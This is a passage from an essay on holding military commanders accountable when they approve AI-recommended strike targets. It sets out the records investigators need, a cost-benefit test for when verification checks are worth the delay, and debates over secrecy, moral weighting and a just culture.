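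| She followed right advice and hit a command post | She made the same checks as in the first row | She approved without opening any image |
| She overrode wrong advice and spared a clinic | She saw the red crescent and rejected the target | She rejected the whole list unread because she disliked the software |

A commander who rejects a correct target nomination also belongs in the second row. She met the standard if she examined the evidence and judged it insufficient, even if a rocket crew escaped as a result.

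Nobody investigates the cases in the last two rows, so an army that wants to catch careless habits early has to look for them. Each month, a reviewer could check 20 of a commander's approvals, chosen at random, to see whether she opened the images. If she skips them one time in ten, the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one approval where she did. The reviewer could then correct her before a careless approval killed anyone.

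### Records the investigator needs

This standard works only if the evidence is preserved. The Dutch state lost the Chora case because it could not explain why its commander had treated a home as a military target. According to an article in the legal magazine JUSTICE, Israeli commanders must consider the underlying sensor data, the time stamps on images and intercepted communications, and then apply their own professional judgment. An army that expects this of its commanders can also save the material they considered.

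| Record | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| Software version and settings | Whether the tests covered this version, and who chose the score that put the building on the list |
| A copy of the screen at the moment of approval | What the commander saw, and what else was one click away |
| Dates of the images and database entries | Whether the score relied on old information, and whether she could tell |
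| Warnings, and who dismissed them | Whether someone considered each warning or cleared them all together |
| Times of the nomination, each image opened, each message and the approval | How long she had, and how she used the time |
| Her reasons, in a sentence | What she believed before anyone knew the result |
| Earlier nominations that staff rejected | Which errors the unit already knew about |
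| Training records and test results | What she and her superiors should have known |

The software should save the screen automatically, because a live display changes as new data arrive. An investigator who opened the entry a week later might find the building correctly marked as a clinic and wonder how anyone had missed it. If each entry took up 50 megabytes, records for the roughly 340 targets a day that US forces struck in Iran would need about 17 gigabytes a day, which would fit on a phone. The records should also be kept outside the command that made the strike, so that nobody under investigation can delete or edit them.

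A commander who had an image open for two seconds almost certainly did not study it, but having it open for a minute does not prove that she did, because she may have been talking to someone else. The Australian officer's proposal to pass unit records up to a higher headquarters would let the headquarters see when several units had recorded the same mistake, which no single file can show, and warn the others.

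### When a check is worth the wait

The investigator still has to decide which checks a competent commander would have made. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that a person is careless if they skip a precaution whose burden is smaller than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

Suppose software identifies a target, and advice of this kind has proved right 90% of the time in this district. If the software is wrong, a strike would kill 20 civilians. Striking at once would therefore cause an expected 2 civilian deaths (10% of 20). A 15-minute check would catch 80% of the errors, so it would avoid 1.6 of those expected deaths. Whether the commander should make the check depends on what she would lose by waiting.

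If the target is a building that will still be there in 15 minutes, and nothing else depends on the timing, she loses nothing by checking, so she should check. If it is a mobile rocket launcher, it may drive away and fire later. Suppose four people would die if it escaped.

| Target | Chance of escape during the check | Expected deaths the check avoids | Expected deaths from waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
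| Fixed building | 0% | 1.6 | 0 | Check |
| Launcher | 30% | 1.6 | 1.2 | Check |
| Launcher | 60% | 1.6 | 2.4 | Skipping the check is not careless |

The answer changes when the chance of escape passes 40%. The table's figures for waiting are slightly too high, because a launcher can escape only if the advice is right that one is there. Correcting for this lowers the last two figures to 1.08 and 2.16 and moves the turning point to about 44%, but the results stay the same.

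Even the commander who refuses a 15-minute check because the launcher has a 60% chance of escaping in that time may have to make a shorter one. If the launcher is equally likely to leave in any minute, it has only about a 12% chance of escaping in the next two minutes, and waiting that long would add about 0.5 expected deaths. Looking at a live image for those two minutes would prevent 1 expected death if it caught half the errors, so her reason for refusing the 15-minute check does not excuse skipping the two-minute one.

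A commander will rarely know these numbers exactly, so the investigator should use the estimates the commander could reasonably have made at the time. If she could reasonably have put the chance of escape anywhere between 35% and 50%, either decision was acceptable. The 90% figure has to come from results in similar districts, because the same software can be much less reliable where few buildings are military. She should not take the number of people inside from the software's estimate. In the clinic case, the estimate of no civilians was based on the assumption that the building was a command post. If that was wrong, the estimate was probably wrong too, and a better figure would have been the number of people usually found in a two-storey building in that street.

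The article *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* contrasts the mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with a 1994 accident during Operation Provide Comfort, a mission to protect Kurds in northern Iraq. American fighter pilots mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing 26 people. The intended target in Belgrade was a fixed building, so there should have been little uncertainty about it, and NATO would have lost almost nothing by checking the address for another day. The pilots had to identify moving aircraft and had less time, but they were not under attack, and an investigator could ask what they would have lost by making another pass.

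### Can an investigator weigh lives by arithmetic?

Under the law of war, a favourable calculation does not by itself make an attack lawful. Dorsey argues that lives are "not mere numbers" and that no calculation made in advance can settle whether an attack is proportionate. She thinks the judgment is meant to be difficult because so much is at stake. A commander who learned to multiply probabilities by deaths might come to treat the result as permission. However, *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) argues that the military use of AI is making the law of targeting more mechanical and more objective.

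The sum has a narrower purpose than the one Dorsey criticises. It tests whether skipping a check was careless, not whether the attack was lawful. A commander must still have enough evidence that the target is military and judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. If she thought the building was equally likely to be a clinic or a command post, a favourable calculation would not permit her to attack. The third row of the table shows only that an investigator should not blame her for refusing to wait 15 minutes.

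The arithmetic also depends on a moral choice to count every life equally. Some officers would give more weight to their own troops, and some lawyers would give more to civilians because they aren't fighting. In the 60% case, the 15-minute check becomes worthwhile if a civilian's life counts for one and a half times a soldier's. The investigator should state the weighting and treat the result as uncertain if a modest change reverses it. Dorsey's concern is still a good reason to keep the calculation off the targeting screen. Armies can use it in training and inquiries, where people have time to question the numbers.

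### Too slow, or too easy on commanders?

Nobody has to answer the nine questions under fire, because they are for the investigator. The commander only has to make the checks that her time allows. The Australian officer's procedures take time, and the legal adviser in the officer's story has only 30 seconds, which would leave six seconds for each of the five questions. But staff can find out before the shift starts which ally supplied the model, whether engineers have updated it and which rules of engagement apply, so that the adviser can concentrate on the target.

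An army can also use some of the time that software saves to verify targets. If a program cuts the preparation of a target from two hours to ten minutes, another five minutes of verification still leaves the army far faster than before. Some genuine targets will escape during those five minutes, and the army will sometimes lose a shot that a less careful enemy would have taken. The law of war already requires attackers to verify targets despite these disadvantages.

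Critics of the armed forces might complain that the standard lets commanders escape blame. A commander could say she did not understand the software, the trainer could say he taught the approved course, and the supplier could say the army accepted the product. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) raises a similar problem for autonomous weapons. A prosecutor has to show that the commander knew or should have known of the danger, which is hard if the machine behaves unpredictably and she lacks the technical knowledge to foresee it.

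Under the standard proposed here, ignorance is a defence only for someone who had no reason to ask. A commander does not need to understand machine learning to ask how often the software has been wrong in her district. An officer who puts a system into service without knowing the answer is also careless, and has usually had months to find out. Armies can make the standard easier to enforce by naming one person responsible for each task, as Ezekannagha recommends for system upkeep, so that if a database goes unchecked, it is clear who should have checked it.

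### Secret records and fear of speaking up

The standard depends on records that armies keep secret. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that the public should not have to trust companies' assurances, and that states should show verifiably that their use of AI is lawful, with companies supplying the information states need. An investigator with a security clearance can read the records without publishing them. The army could then release the findings without the images, which would reveal little to an enemy. For instance, it could say that the data were six years old, that the screen did not show their date, and that the commander had four minutes to decide.

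A standard of care does not help when a government prefers to say nothing. The American scholar Jerry Mashaw lists six things to settle about any form of accountability: who must answer, to whom, for what, through what process, by what standard, and with what consequences. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, applies his list to military technology. The investigator's nine questions cover who, for what and by what standard, but a questionnaire cannot settle to whom an army must answer. After the Minab strike, the investigators reported to Central Command, whose own targeting was at issue. Investigators would do better to report to an inspector outside the chain of command who has a right to the records and a duty to report to the legislature.

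Commanders may also write less if they know that their notes could be used against them. A careless commander might record a false reason, and a careful one might leave out an honest doubt because it would look bad after a death. A just culture reduces this danger by making punishment unlikely for someone who admits an ordinary mistake. Dickinson's preferred remedy, administrative accountability, suits such a culture. It covers inquiries, discipline and reforms within the armed forces, so an officer can receive a mild penalty while the procedure that led to the mistake is changed. It relies on officials who are willing to act, but Dickinson expects these accountability procedures to create a group of experts inside the government who take the rules seriously.

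Some fear of punishment will remain, because no army can promise immunity to a commander who ignored a warning that a building was a clinic. The army can at least treat early honesty as a reason for leniency and falsifying records as a more serious offence than the original mistake. It can also show commanders that records protect them. If the building turns out to be a clinic, a commander's best defence is a note such as "second image checked, no markings, data from this morning".
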